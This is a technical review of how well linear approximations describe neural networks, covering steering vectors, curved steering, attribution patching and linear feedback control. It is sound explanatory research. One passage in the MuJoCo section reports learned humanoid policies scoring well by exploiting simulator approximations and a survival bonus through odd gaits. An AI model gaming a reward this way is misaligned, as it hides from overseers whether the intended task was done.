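If m were a linear function of the activation, m = g·a + c, then adding λs to a would change m by λ(g·s) on every input. Doubling λ would double the effect, the effect would have the same sign on every input, and the effects of two vectors would add up.

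These predictions can fail separately. Let m = xy, where x and y are two coordinates of the activation and y is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest. Pushing x by 1 changes m by y, and pushing it by 2 changes m by 2y. The effect is exactly proportional to the size of the push on each input, but it has the wrong sign on half of them. Additivity also fails. If x and y both start at 1, pushing either one by 1 raises m by 1, but pushing both raises it by 3 instead of 2. Smaller pushes reduce this error, since pushing both by 0.1 raises m by 0.21 instead of 0.2, but the effect of pushing x still has the wrong sign on half the inputs.

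### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering often works on average. Panickssery and colleagues found that it clearly changed several behaviours, including sycophancy, in two Llama 2 models, on multiple-choice questions and in free text. At steering strengths of 1 and −1, the models lost only a couple of percentage points on a general-knowledge test, though large strengths made their writing worse. Eric Bigelow and colleagues showed in 2025 that when a concept has its own direction, steering raises the concept's log-probability linearly.

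The averages hide large differences between inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that the same vector had strong effects on some inputs, little effect on others and the opposite of the intended effect on many. Part of the variation came from the models' preferences for particular answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even though the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in another, so steerability seemed to depend mostly on the dataset. Some vectors also stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

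Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how common the reversals are in Llama 2 7B Chat. The study used 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 others to test it. At a dose of 1, about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. On the six most steerable datasets, m rose by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the style of training prompt. That is equivalent to multiplying the odds by 8 to 23, but 9.5% to 22.5% of questions still moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, about half did.

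A common measure of steerability averages m over all the test questions at each dose from −1.5 to 1.5 and takes the slope of the best-fitting line. If m rises by 2 on two-thirds of the questions and falls by 1 on the rest, the average still rises by 1, so the slope is positive even though m fell on a third of the questions. Fitting a line also assumes that m changes linearly with the dose, so the slope cannot be used to test whether it does.

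### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun found that steering worked better, and reversed less often, when the individual differences a⁺ − a⁻ pointed in similar directions. He measured this agreement as the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector.

The lengths of the vectors show how weak the agreement is, because opposing differences cancel when averaged, which shortens the steering vector. For example, two differences of length 1 that point 60 degrees to either side of an axis average to a vector of length 0.5. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the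 least steerable. The steering vector would then account for only about a quarter of the squared length of the differences in the most steerable datasets, and less than a sixteenth in the least steerable.

Braun's other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of answer. He projected the activations onto that direction and divided the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread around each. Datasets with a larger ratio were easier to steer. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues had reported both predictors earlier, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), and concluded that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

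This explanation fits the differences between behaviours, but Braun's comparison of seven styles of training prompt complicates it. Adding instructions or worked examples made the activation differences from individual pairs agree much more closely. With some styles, ten pairs were enough to determine the direction almost completely for most datasets. Yet no style steered clearly better than the others, and with every style the answers to many questions shifted the wrong way. Closer agreement within the training data is therefore not enough to make a vector reliable. This may be because the differences describe how activations vary between two answers, whereas the effect of a push also depends on how the later layers respond to it on each input, as in the example m = xy.

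Braun also found that trained linear classifiers separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that those behaviours had usable directions, because he checked each classifier on the same 1,000 activations he had fitted it to, and each activation had 4,096 dimensions. Some direction will almost always separate that few points in that many dimensions, even if their labels are random.

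### Doses and combinations

Fewer of these studies test whether the effects of separate pushes add together. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work on vectors for personality traits in which some traits stopped increasing as the push grew stronger. The vectors for different traits also overlapped, and adding several produced behaviour far from the intended combination.

If the response were linear, the effects of two overlapping vectors would still add up, although each vector would also change the other's trait. For a smooth response, the leading error in adding the separate effects of pushes u and v is u·Hv, where H is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives. In the example m = xy, this term is the extra 1 that appeared when both coordinates moved. A researcher can measure the error by subtracting the sum of the separate effects from the effect of the combined push.

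### Following a curve between weekdays

Steering may also fail because it moves activations in a straight line, while natural activations lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. They then drew a smooth curve through these averages, following the natural order of the answers. The curve was closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

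They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. The output for each question was a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other words combined. They again averaged the lists over questions with the same answer and took the square root of each probability. This makes the straight-line distance between two lists proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The outputs have an order because the model gives most of the probability to one answer and much of the rest to the neighbouring answers.

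If the two curves match, the distance between two answers along one curve should be proportional to the distance along the other. The first two columns of numbers in the table show how well distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve.

| Answers | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation when steering along the curve | Deviation when steering straight |
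|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the order that the researchers chose could produce much of the pattern by itself. Suppose the centroids for the letters were scattered at random in many dimensions, all about equally far apart. A curve through them in alphabetical order would get longer by a similar amount with each letter, and so would a curve through the outputs. Distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly, even though straight-line distances would carry almost no information.

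The steering experiment is a better test. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one centroid to another through 50 points, inserted each point into the model, and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 questions. When they followed the curve, the probability moved through the days in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. When they followed a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the line unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single answer.

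The jump happens because a point halfway along the straight line is the average of the Monday and Thursday activations. It contains half of whatever is specific to each of those days and nothing specific to Tuesday or Wednesday. In a simplified model, each day's activation is a point on a circle of radius 1 plus a component of length 1 in a direction that no other day shares, and each day's score is the inner product with that day's activation. A day scores 2 at its own activation. Halfway between Monday and Thursday, those two days score 0.55 each, while Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20. Monday therefore scores highest among the days for the first half of the path and Thursday for the second, and Tuesday and Wednesday never do. Because all the scores are low in the middle, an unrelated word may score higher there.

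A flat circle alone would not cause the jump. Without the separate components, Tuesday and Wednesday would still score 0.20 in the middle, but Monday and Thursday would score only 0.05. On a flat, evenly spaced circle, straight-line distances would also correlate with distances around the circle at about 0.99, but the correlation in the table is 0.89. So the weekday activations must differ in more than their positions on the circle that Engels and colleagues found.

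The last two columns of the table give the total Bhattacharyya distance between the outputs along each path and the curve of natural outputs. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 0.35 between certainty about Monday and an even split between Monday and Thursday. Steering along the curve reduced the total by an average factor of 2.8. But that path was built to pass through the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids, so one would expect it to produce those days in order. A path made of short straight lines from each day to the next might do nearly as well, which would fit Gupta and colleagues' finding that the model has seven discrete weekday states.

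Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, using optimization to find activations that would produce chosen points on the output curve. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is stronger evidence of a link between the two curves, because the optimization aimed only at the outputs. However, it could search only 32 of the 64 dimensions in which the researchers had fitted the activation curve.

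The results were similar when the model learned a grid of arbitrary words from its prompt. Following a curved surface moved the prediction along one axis of the grid with little change along the other, while a straight path again made the prediction jump. In a small network that predicts video of a car in a valley, the straight path blurred the car and then made it jump, while the curved path moved it smoothly uphill. The distance correlations for the car, 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line, are not independent evidence, because the researchers calculated that test's output probabilities from the distances between activations and centroids.

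A straight push can also change a property it was meant to preserve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and its predictions came to match the distribution. They then steered activations for a mean of 300 straight towards those for a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 in both cases. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were much more spread out. Mixing the two distributions equally would have a similar effect, giving a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Steering along the curve of activations avoided most of the extra spread.

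Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts at steering failed because they followed straight lines while the representations were curved. Their experiments do not yet show that this explains the reversals Tan and colleagues found, because they covered only concepts with a known order whose names were the answers, and the results were averaged over prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues list sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts still to test.

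### Curved distance divided by straight distance

Before steering, a researcher can check for curvature by dividing the distance between two activations, measured along the surface the data lie on, by the straight-line distance between them. On a flat surface the ratio is 1. On a circle of evenly spaced weekdays, it is 1.03 for days one apart, 1.15 for two apart and 1.38 for three apart. The ratio therefore depends on which two activations are compared, and the same concept may be nearly flat over short distances and strongly curved over long ones.

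Xu and colleagues used the ratio on about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They linked each persona's average activation to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between personas through that network. They then tested whether the length of this route predicts which of two personas behaves more like a third. On Llama 3.1 8B, it did so with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. The gain over straight-line distance was 11 to 12 percentage points among the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios, and at most 1.5 points among the quarter with the lowest.

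Steering showed the same pattern. For the most curved quarter of pairs on Llama, the curved method raised the consistency score of the intermediate personas from 0.58 to 0.72. Moving between neighbouring personas without smoothing the path gave 0.67, so much of the benefit came from passing near real examples. For the flattest quarter, all the methods performed about equally. Xu and colleagues recommend the curved method when the ratio exceeds 1.2, as it did for about 60% of random pairs.

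In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) computed a similar ratio for activations related to concepts such as wealth-seeking and self-awareness. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them, and measured distances using the reconstructions. The ratios were often well above 1 and differed between concepts. On artificial data whose curvature they could set, their curved steering method had the clearest advantage when the curvature was high.

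Both ratios depend on more than curvature. Raval and colleagues divide a distance based on the reconstructed activations by a straight distance between the compressed coordinates, so a flat autoencoder that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3. Their curved distance also grows where the autoencoders disagree, which may reflect a lack of data. Xu and colleagues give more weight to movement in rare directions, and their route hops between scattered points, which makes it longer than a straight line even on a flat surface. The threshold of 1.2 therefore applies only to their method. Someone using another method could first run it on artificial flat data with the same number of points and a similar spread, and use the result as a baseline.

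### What the curved methods need

To build a curve like those of Wurgaft and colleagues, a researcher has to label the activations, put the labels in order and decide whether the curve is closed. This is easy for weekdays, but it is not obvious how to do it for honesty or sycophancy.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) remove some of these requirements in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They train an encoder so that two activations are far apart in its coordinates when the model's outputs for them differ greatly. Their method needs a list of possible answers, but it doesn't need a label for each prompt or a prior choice of a loop or a line. On the four tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues, the probability of the target answer at the end of the path was 1.4 to 5.7 times as high as with the better of the two older methods. The outputs along the way were more natural for weekdays and months, but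 less natural for letters and ages, which have many more possible answers.

Curveball Steering maps activations into a space of squared or cubed terms and takes a straight step there, without needing an explicit curve. It can only approximately convert the result back into an activation, so it calculates what the mapping loses from the original activation and adds that part back after the step.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. For 2,000 personas, Xu and colleagues needed about 45 minutes per model to collect the activations and another 15 to estimate the geometry. A steering vector needs only the first step, and 250 pairs of answers were enough in Braun's experiments. A curve is also more flexible, so it can fit chance patterns in the sample, much as a flexible probe can.

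### Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

Researchers also use linear approximations to find out which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. In activation patching, they replace one component's activation with its activation from another prompt, as in the tests of alignment maps, and measure the change in the output. For example, they might run the model on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, and patch in a component's activation from the same question about Beijing. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component matters for the answer.

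Each patch requires a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that a model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate. If a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, and L is the output measure, then

change in L ≈ (a′ − a)·∇L(a).

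Two forward runs give all the activations and one backward run gives all the gradients, so the number of runs does not depend on the number of components.

The estimate can fail badly when a function has levelled off, or saturated. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is 0.99966 at x = 8, and its slope there is only 0.000335. If a patch moves x from 8 to −8, the gradient estimate of the change is −16 × 0.000335, or about −0.005. The sigmoid actually falls from almost 1 to almost 0, a change of about −0.999. The estimate is too small by a factor of nearly 190, so a component that controls the result looks irrelevant.

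This happens in a transformer's attention, which sets how much each token draws on every other token. Attention scores a query vector from one token against key vectors from the others, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its score. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the gradient with respect to that token's key is close to zero, even though replacing the key could shift the head's attention entirely to other tokens.

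Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each replaced key or query and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the sigmoid example, it would start from the true change of −0.999. Doing this for every key and query takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small. AtP\* repeats the backward run once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Effects that cancel in the ordinary estimate reappear in some of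 these estimates.

### How often the gradient is wrong

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every other fast method they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. AtP\* still missed a small minority of components.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports larger problems. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

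The two results are compatible because Kramár and colleagues mainly measure how much checking it takes to find the important components, while Zhang and Wang test whether the estimated sizes are right. An estimate can be wrong by 20% and still put a component near the top of the list, where a researcher will check it with a real patch.

Zhang and Wang propose adding the second-order term, ½δ·Hδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the Hessian of the output measure. Two backward passes give this term for one component without computing all of H. For larger changes, they split δ into several steps and recalculate the first and second derivatives at each step. The table shows the error for some of their tests. In the names task, the model must identify which of two people receives something.

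| Model and task | Gradient only (%) | With second-order term (%) | Five corrected steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The second-order term made the estimates for Pythia on the names task much worse, because the patches moved the activations too far for it to be accurate. The term has the same limitation in the sigmoid example, where it changes the estimate from −0.005 to −0.048, still about 20 times too small, while five corrected steps give −0.949. The factual tasks are harder to explain. In Zhang and Wang's formula, using five steps instead of one divides the upper limit on the remaining error by 25, yet the measured errors barely fell. Either the output changes very abruptly along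 the path, or something other than a smooth remainder causes most of the error.

The second-order term can also warn that the first-order estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and treat a ratio above about 0.3 as suspicious. In the sigmoid example, the ratio is 8. On Pythia 410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The ratio would miss the error for a ReLU unit whose input moves from −4 to 4, because both derivatives are zero at the start.

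Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore consider fixes such as AtP\* incomplete, but AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly rather than relying on local curvature. They left AtP\* out of their comparison because it scores different components, so their results do not show how much error it would leave.

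A researcher who uses attribution patching only to choose candidates can catch overestimates by actually patching the top components. Underestimates are harder to find because an important component may be far down the list. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components together and comparing the results for groups with and without each one. If the effects are roughly additive, this gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect that attribution patching missed.

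## Whether linear feedback describes an agent

Steering experiments measure how a push changes a model's output. An agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next. The simplest rule for choosing these actions is linear feedback, which makes each action proportional to the distance from a target. Control theorists know conditions under which no other rule does better, so one can ask whether a trained agent meets them.

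### The linear quadratic regulator

Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) as the simplest non-trivial kind of optimal control problem. In one dimension, a state x responds to an action u as

next x = ax + bu + e,

where a says how the state develops on its own, b is the strength of the action and e is a random disturbance that averages zero. The controller measures x before each action and pays qx² + ru² at every step, so q is the price of being off target and r is the price of effort.

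The best action comes from working backwards. Leave out the disturbance for now, and suppose that the lowest possible total cost from state x is mx². The controller should then choose the u that minimizes

qx² + ru² + m(ax + bu)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −kx, where k = abm/(r + b²m).

With this action, the total has to equal mx² again, which determines m:

m = q + a²m − (abm)²/(r + b²m).

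This is the Riccati equation. With several state variables, the letters stand for matrices, but the best action is still a linear function of the state.

Suppose a = 1.5, b = 1, q = 0.5 and r = 1, so the deviation grows by half at each step without control. The positive solution is m = 2, which gives k = 1. From x = 10, the controller applies −10, and the state falls to 5 and halves again at every later step. The total cost is 2 × 10² = 200.

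The disturbance raises the average cost but does not change the best action. The average of m(ax + bu + e)² is m(ax + bu)² plus m times the variance of e, because the cross term averages zero. The extra amount does not depend on u, so the same u is still best. In the example, a disturbance with variance 1 adds 2 to the average cost of each step. With other cost functions, noise can change the best action. A driver beside a cliff should keep further from the edge when the steering is unreliable, because an error towards the edge is far worse than an error away from it.

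Recht defends LQR as a baseline by arguing that engineers work hard to make systems respond linearly and choose the cost function themselves. Nobody designs a learned agent's environment that way, so we have to test by experiment whether linear feedback describes the agent.

### Walking with a linear policy

The best-known successes of linear feedback come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers train robots to swim, hop and walk. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained policies that multiply the joint positions and velocities by a matrix to get the motor torques, and compared their scores with published ones for neural networks. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies by an even simpler method. It changes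 all the weights by random amounts, runs the robot with those changes and with their opposites, and moves the weights towards whichever scored higher.

| Simulated robot | Linear policy, 2017 | Neural network | Best linear policy, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
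| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

The last column favors the linear policies because it gives the best result over all the settings and random seeds that Mania and colleagues tried while tuning. Neural networks trained with a newer method, soft actor-critic, scored about 11,500 points on the half-cheetah after ten million simulated steps, compared with 5,024 for a linear policy. The humanoid scores include 5 points for every step on which the robot has not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Without that bonus, the 2017 scores are roughly 1,440 and 1,480. The linear and neural policies remain close, but most of each original score was the bonus for not falling.

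These linear policies control robots whose dynamics are nonlinear. In a linear system under linear feedback, a deviation dies away, grows, or oscillates with an amplitude set by its initial value. Such a system cannot settle into a stride of fixed length and return to it after a small disturbance. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the learned gaits as limit cycles, which do recover in this way, so the gaits must depend on nonlinear parts of the simulation, such as feet striking the ground.

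The benchmarks were also easy. Each run began with the robot in nearly the same upright position, and the policies worked only near the states they had visited in training. A small push made the walker fall, and the swimmer could not turn if something changed its heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues then designed harder versions in which, for example, the walker sometimes started on the ground. A linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than a neural network's. The best policy was a linear function of 500 random sine waves of the measurements, so it was linear in its weights but not in the state.

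Recht concludes that the MuJoCo tasks are much easier than researchers had believed, and that success on them may come more from exploiting the simulator's approximations than from learning to walk. Some of the gaits that Mania and colleagues' humanoids learned support this, such as hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirl.

Both studies trained linear policies from scratch rather than linearizing a trained neural network. They show that the tasks have good linear solutions, but not that the neural agents had learned one, because two policies with the same score can respond quite differently to a push.

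### Finding the best linear policy

A related result concerns learning. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent on the policy reaches the best possible LQR controller. This is not obvious, because the cost is a nonlinear function of k even when everything else is linear. Without noise, and starting from x = 1, it is

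C(k) = (q + rk²)/(1 − (a − bk)²)

as long as a − bk lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, the cost is 4.5 at k = 0.6, 2 at k = 1 and 6 at k = 2. At k = 0.5 or below, the deviation never dies away and the cost is infinite.

With three or more state variables, averaging two policies that each stabilize the system can produce one that does not, much as averaging the weights of two separately trained networks can produce a network with higher loss than either. Fazel and colleagues showed that gradient descent still finds the optimal policy, because the difference between a policy's cost and the lowest possible cost is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient, so a policy with zero gradient is optimal. The proof requires a starting policy that already stabilizes the system and starting states that vary in every direction.

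The theorem assumes linear dynamics and a linear policy, so it cannot show that agents trained on other problems become linear. It also doesn't imply that policy gradient is efficient. On a small LQR problem, Recht found that policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples as estimating the dynamics and solving the Riccati equation.

### A pendulum with a weak motor

Linear feedback fails on some simple tasks because the right action takes the system away from its target. Suppose a motor turns a pendulum, but has only half the torque it would need to hold the pendulum horizontal. Let θ be the angle from upright, in radians, and ω the rate at which it changes. In suitable units, the rule

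torque = −2θ − 2ω

keeps the pendulum balanced once it is nearly upright, where the pull of gravity is almost proportional to the angle.

If the pendulum starts at rest at the bottom, the same rule computes far more torque than the motor can produce, so the motor pushes at full strength in one direction. The pendulum rises to about 64 degrees from the bottom and falls back. Friction eventually brings it to rest at 30 degrees, where the motor's torque balances gravity.

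If there is little friction, the motor is strong enough to get the pendulum upright. When the pendulum stops at 64 degrees, the motor can reverse and push it back down, away from upright. Gravity and the motor both speed it up on the way down, and it swings through the bottom and passes upright on the other side.

A linear rule could produce this motion by pushing in proportion to ω, which adds energy on every swing. But a rule that balances the pendulum upright has to push against ω, and over a complete swing it never adds energy, even when the motor is at its limit, so no single linear rule can both swing the pendulum up and balance it. Engineers commonly use one rule for the swing-up and switch to linear feedback near the top.

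### Optimal controllers with no margin for error

Linear feedback can also fail when the system is linear. LQR assumes that the controller measures the state directly. If the measurements are noisy or incomplete and the noise is Gaussian, the best controller first estimates the state with a Kalman filter and then applies the LQR rule to the estimate. This is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller.

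*Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, a 1978 paper by the control theorist John Doyle, showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margin, so even a small error in the model can make one unstable.

Doyle's example has two state variables, of which the controller measures one. Let f be the strength of the feedback and d the weight that the filter gives to new measurements. If the motor is s times as strong as the designer assumed, the system is unstable whenever

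s > 1 + 1/(fd).

With f = d = 10, a motor slightly more than 1% too strong is enough. With f = d = 100, the limit is 0.01%. Such values arise when the designer penalizes deviations heavily and expects disturbances that are large compared with the measurement noise. A controller that measures both variables directly is much safer. With the same feedback strength of 10, it tolerates any motor with more than a fifth of the assumed strength.

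A linear model that is accurate to within 1% may therefore be good enough for one controller and dangerous for another. In Recht's example, based on cooling a data centre, three heat sources each get about 1% hotter per step when left alone. If the estimated growth for one source is slightly below zero, the controller treats that source as cooling by itself and cools it too little. In Recht's simulations, controllers that assumed the estimates were exact often failed to stabilize the true system, while a design that allowed for errors did better. Recht adds that the simpler approach of assuming the estimates are exact seems to work well in industry.

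### Two controllers with different information

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen described a control problem in which linear rules are far from optimal, even though the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. A number x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. One controller measures x exactly and may shift it by u. A second controller measures the shifted number with noise of standard deviation 1 and guesses the shifted number. The total cost is 0.04u² plus the squared error of the guess.

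| Strategy | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Best pair of linear rules | 0.96 |
| Shift x to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative | 0.40 |
| Best strategies from later numerical searches | about 0.167 |

Moving x to 5 or −5 makes it easy to guess, because the two values can be confused only if the noise exceeds 5. Nearly all of the remaining penalty comes from moving x. The best strategies known use more than two levels, so x doesn't have to move as far.

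If the second controller also received the first one's measurement, linear rules would be optimal again. The total cost could be zero, since the first controller could leave x alone and the second would know its value. Witsenhausen's problem is hard because the first action affects both the state and what the second controller can learn about it. A single agent that cannot remember its earlier observations faces the same problem. In LQR the noise did not affect the best action, but here it is the reason to use a nonlinear rule.

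### Controllers and searchers

Linear feedback turns a measurement into an action without comparing alternatives. In *Without models*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, Richard Kennaway argued that a system can hold a variable at its target without containing a model of what it controls. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too cold, without having to predict the weather or the loss of heat through the walls. Some readers replied that a working controller must contain an implicit model, because its settings have to suit the system it controls.

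Each side is partly right about the one-dimensional LQR. The gain k = 1 depends on a, b, q and r, so it reflects the system the controller was designed for. But a = 1.2 and q = 3.8 also give k = 1, so k does not determine the system, and the controller cannot use k to predict anything.

Abram Demski took up a similar question in *Selection vs Control* (2019), in response to a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. That paper defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches for options that score well on an explicit objective. Demski calls this selection. A selection process tries many candidates and gets feedback on each, and only the final choice matters. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows one path, and every action on it matters. Demski objected that a definition based on search excludes thermostats but may also exclude much more powerful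 systems. A missile could track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula, without searching.

A chess program belongs in both the selection and control groups, because it has to play one real game and chooses its moves by searching through many imagined ones. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object.

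Two agents may behave identically in familiar conditions even if one stores only k = 1 and the other stores a, b, q and r and searches for the best action at every step. Suppose the motor then loses half its strength, so b falls to 0.5. Under the stored rule, a deviation of 10 now stays at 10. The agent that searches can redo the calculation with the new b, which gives k = 1.78, and the deviation shrinks by 39% per step. Distinguishing the two agents therefore requires changing the conditions or inspecting their internals.

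Researchers have studied the internals of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and the player often has to walk away from a target to get behind the box that belongs there. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on the game with no built-in model or search procedure. It solved more levels when it had extra computation time before its first move.

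Thomas Bush and colleagues examined an agent of this design in 2025. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Using the probes, they could read a plan from the activations, and the plan improved during the extra computation. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations changed the plan, and the agent then followed the new route. Bush and colleagues compare the way plans develop to a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

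The plan is therefore linear in the sense that a linear probe can read it and adding a vector can change it. But the agent builds the plan through repeated nonlinear computation, and no fixed matrix turns the positions of the boxes into the right move. Success with linear probes is therefore not evidence that an agent acts by linear feedback. The Sokoban agent fits Demski's description of a chess program, since it acts as a controller in the game and does something like a search internally. However, it is a small network trained on one game, and a readable plan does not by itself prove that the network scores and compares several complete plans.

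### Feedback inside a language model

In control theory, a language model can also be the system under control instead of the controller. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats successive layers as successive time steps. The state is the activation, the action is the steering vector, and the error is the difference of means used to compute that vector.

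Common steering methods amount to proportional control, in which the push is a fixed multiple of the current error. Proportional control leaves some error if a disturbance persists. Suppose the push removes half the error at each layer, while the layer's own computation adds 1. The error settles at 2, where the push removes 1 and the layer adds 1 back.

A PID controller adds an integral term and a derivative term. The integral term responds to the sum of past errors. In the example, if it contributes a tenth of that sum, the sum grows until it reaches 10. The integral term then cancels the whole disturbance, leaving no error. This correction builds up slowly, so the error may overshoot. The derivative term limits the overshoot by opposing rapid changes. Nguyen and colleagues saw this pattern in a random network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5 3B. Proportional control left part of the initial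 error. Adding the integral term removed it but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

They report that PID steering consistently outperformed earlier methods. An independent comparison in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) was less favourable. It tested PID steering against Mean-AcT, a proportional method, on six models. PID steering reduced toxicity more than Mean-AcT on only two of them, and by less than the variation between runs. On two of the others, though, Mean-AcT made the text much less fluent. Skifstad and colleagues also point out that PID steering calculates its corrections in advance from average activations, so it cannot respond to the text the model is processing.

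Their own method, activation-LQR, does respond. It linearizes each layer around the average activation for desired text, such as non-toxic prompts, and solves the Riccati equation backwards from the last layer to get a matrix K for each layer. If z is the current activation, v the direction of the feature and β the target reading, the push at that layer is

u = (β − v·z)Kv.

If the reading already matches the target, the push is zero. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the matrices account for how later layers will transform each push.

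### How similar the layers' Jacobians are

Calculating new Jacobians for every token would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues calculate the matrices once and reuse them. This makes sense only if a layer's Jacobian is similar for different texts. They compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. For arbitrary prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts on a single topic, the score was more consistent, at around 0.5 in the middle layers.

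The score is a lenient test of linearity. It compares only the few directions in which a layer's output responds most strongly, and ignores which inputs cause the response. For example, one Jacobian might turn a push on the first input coordinate into a change in the first output, and another might turn a push on the second input coordinate into the same change. The formula gives them a score of 1, although a push on the first input coordinate has no effect under the second Jacobian. A Jacobian and its negative also score 1, even though they turn the same push into opposite changes in the output.

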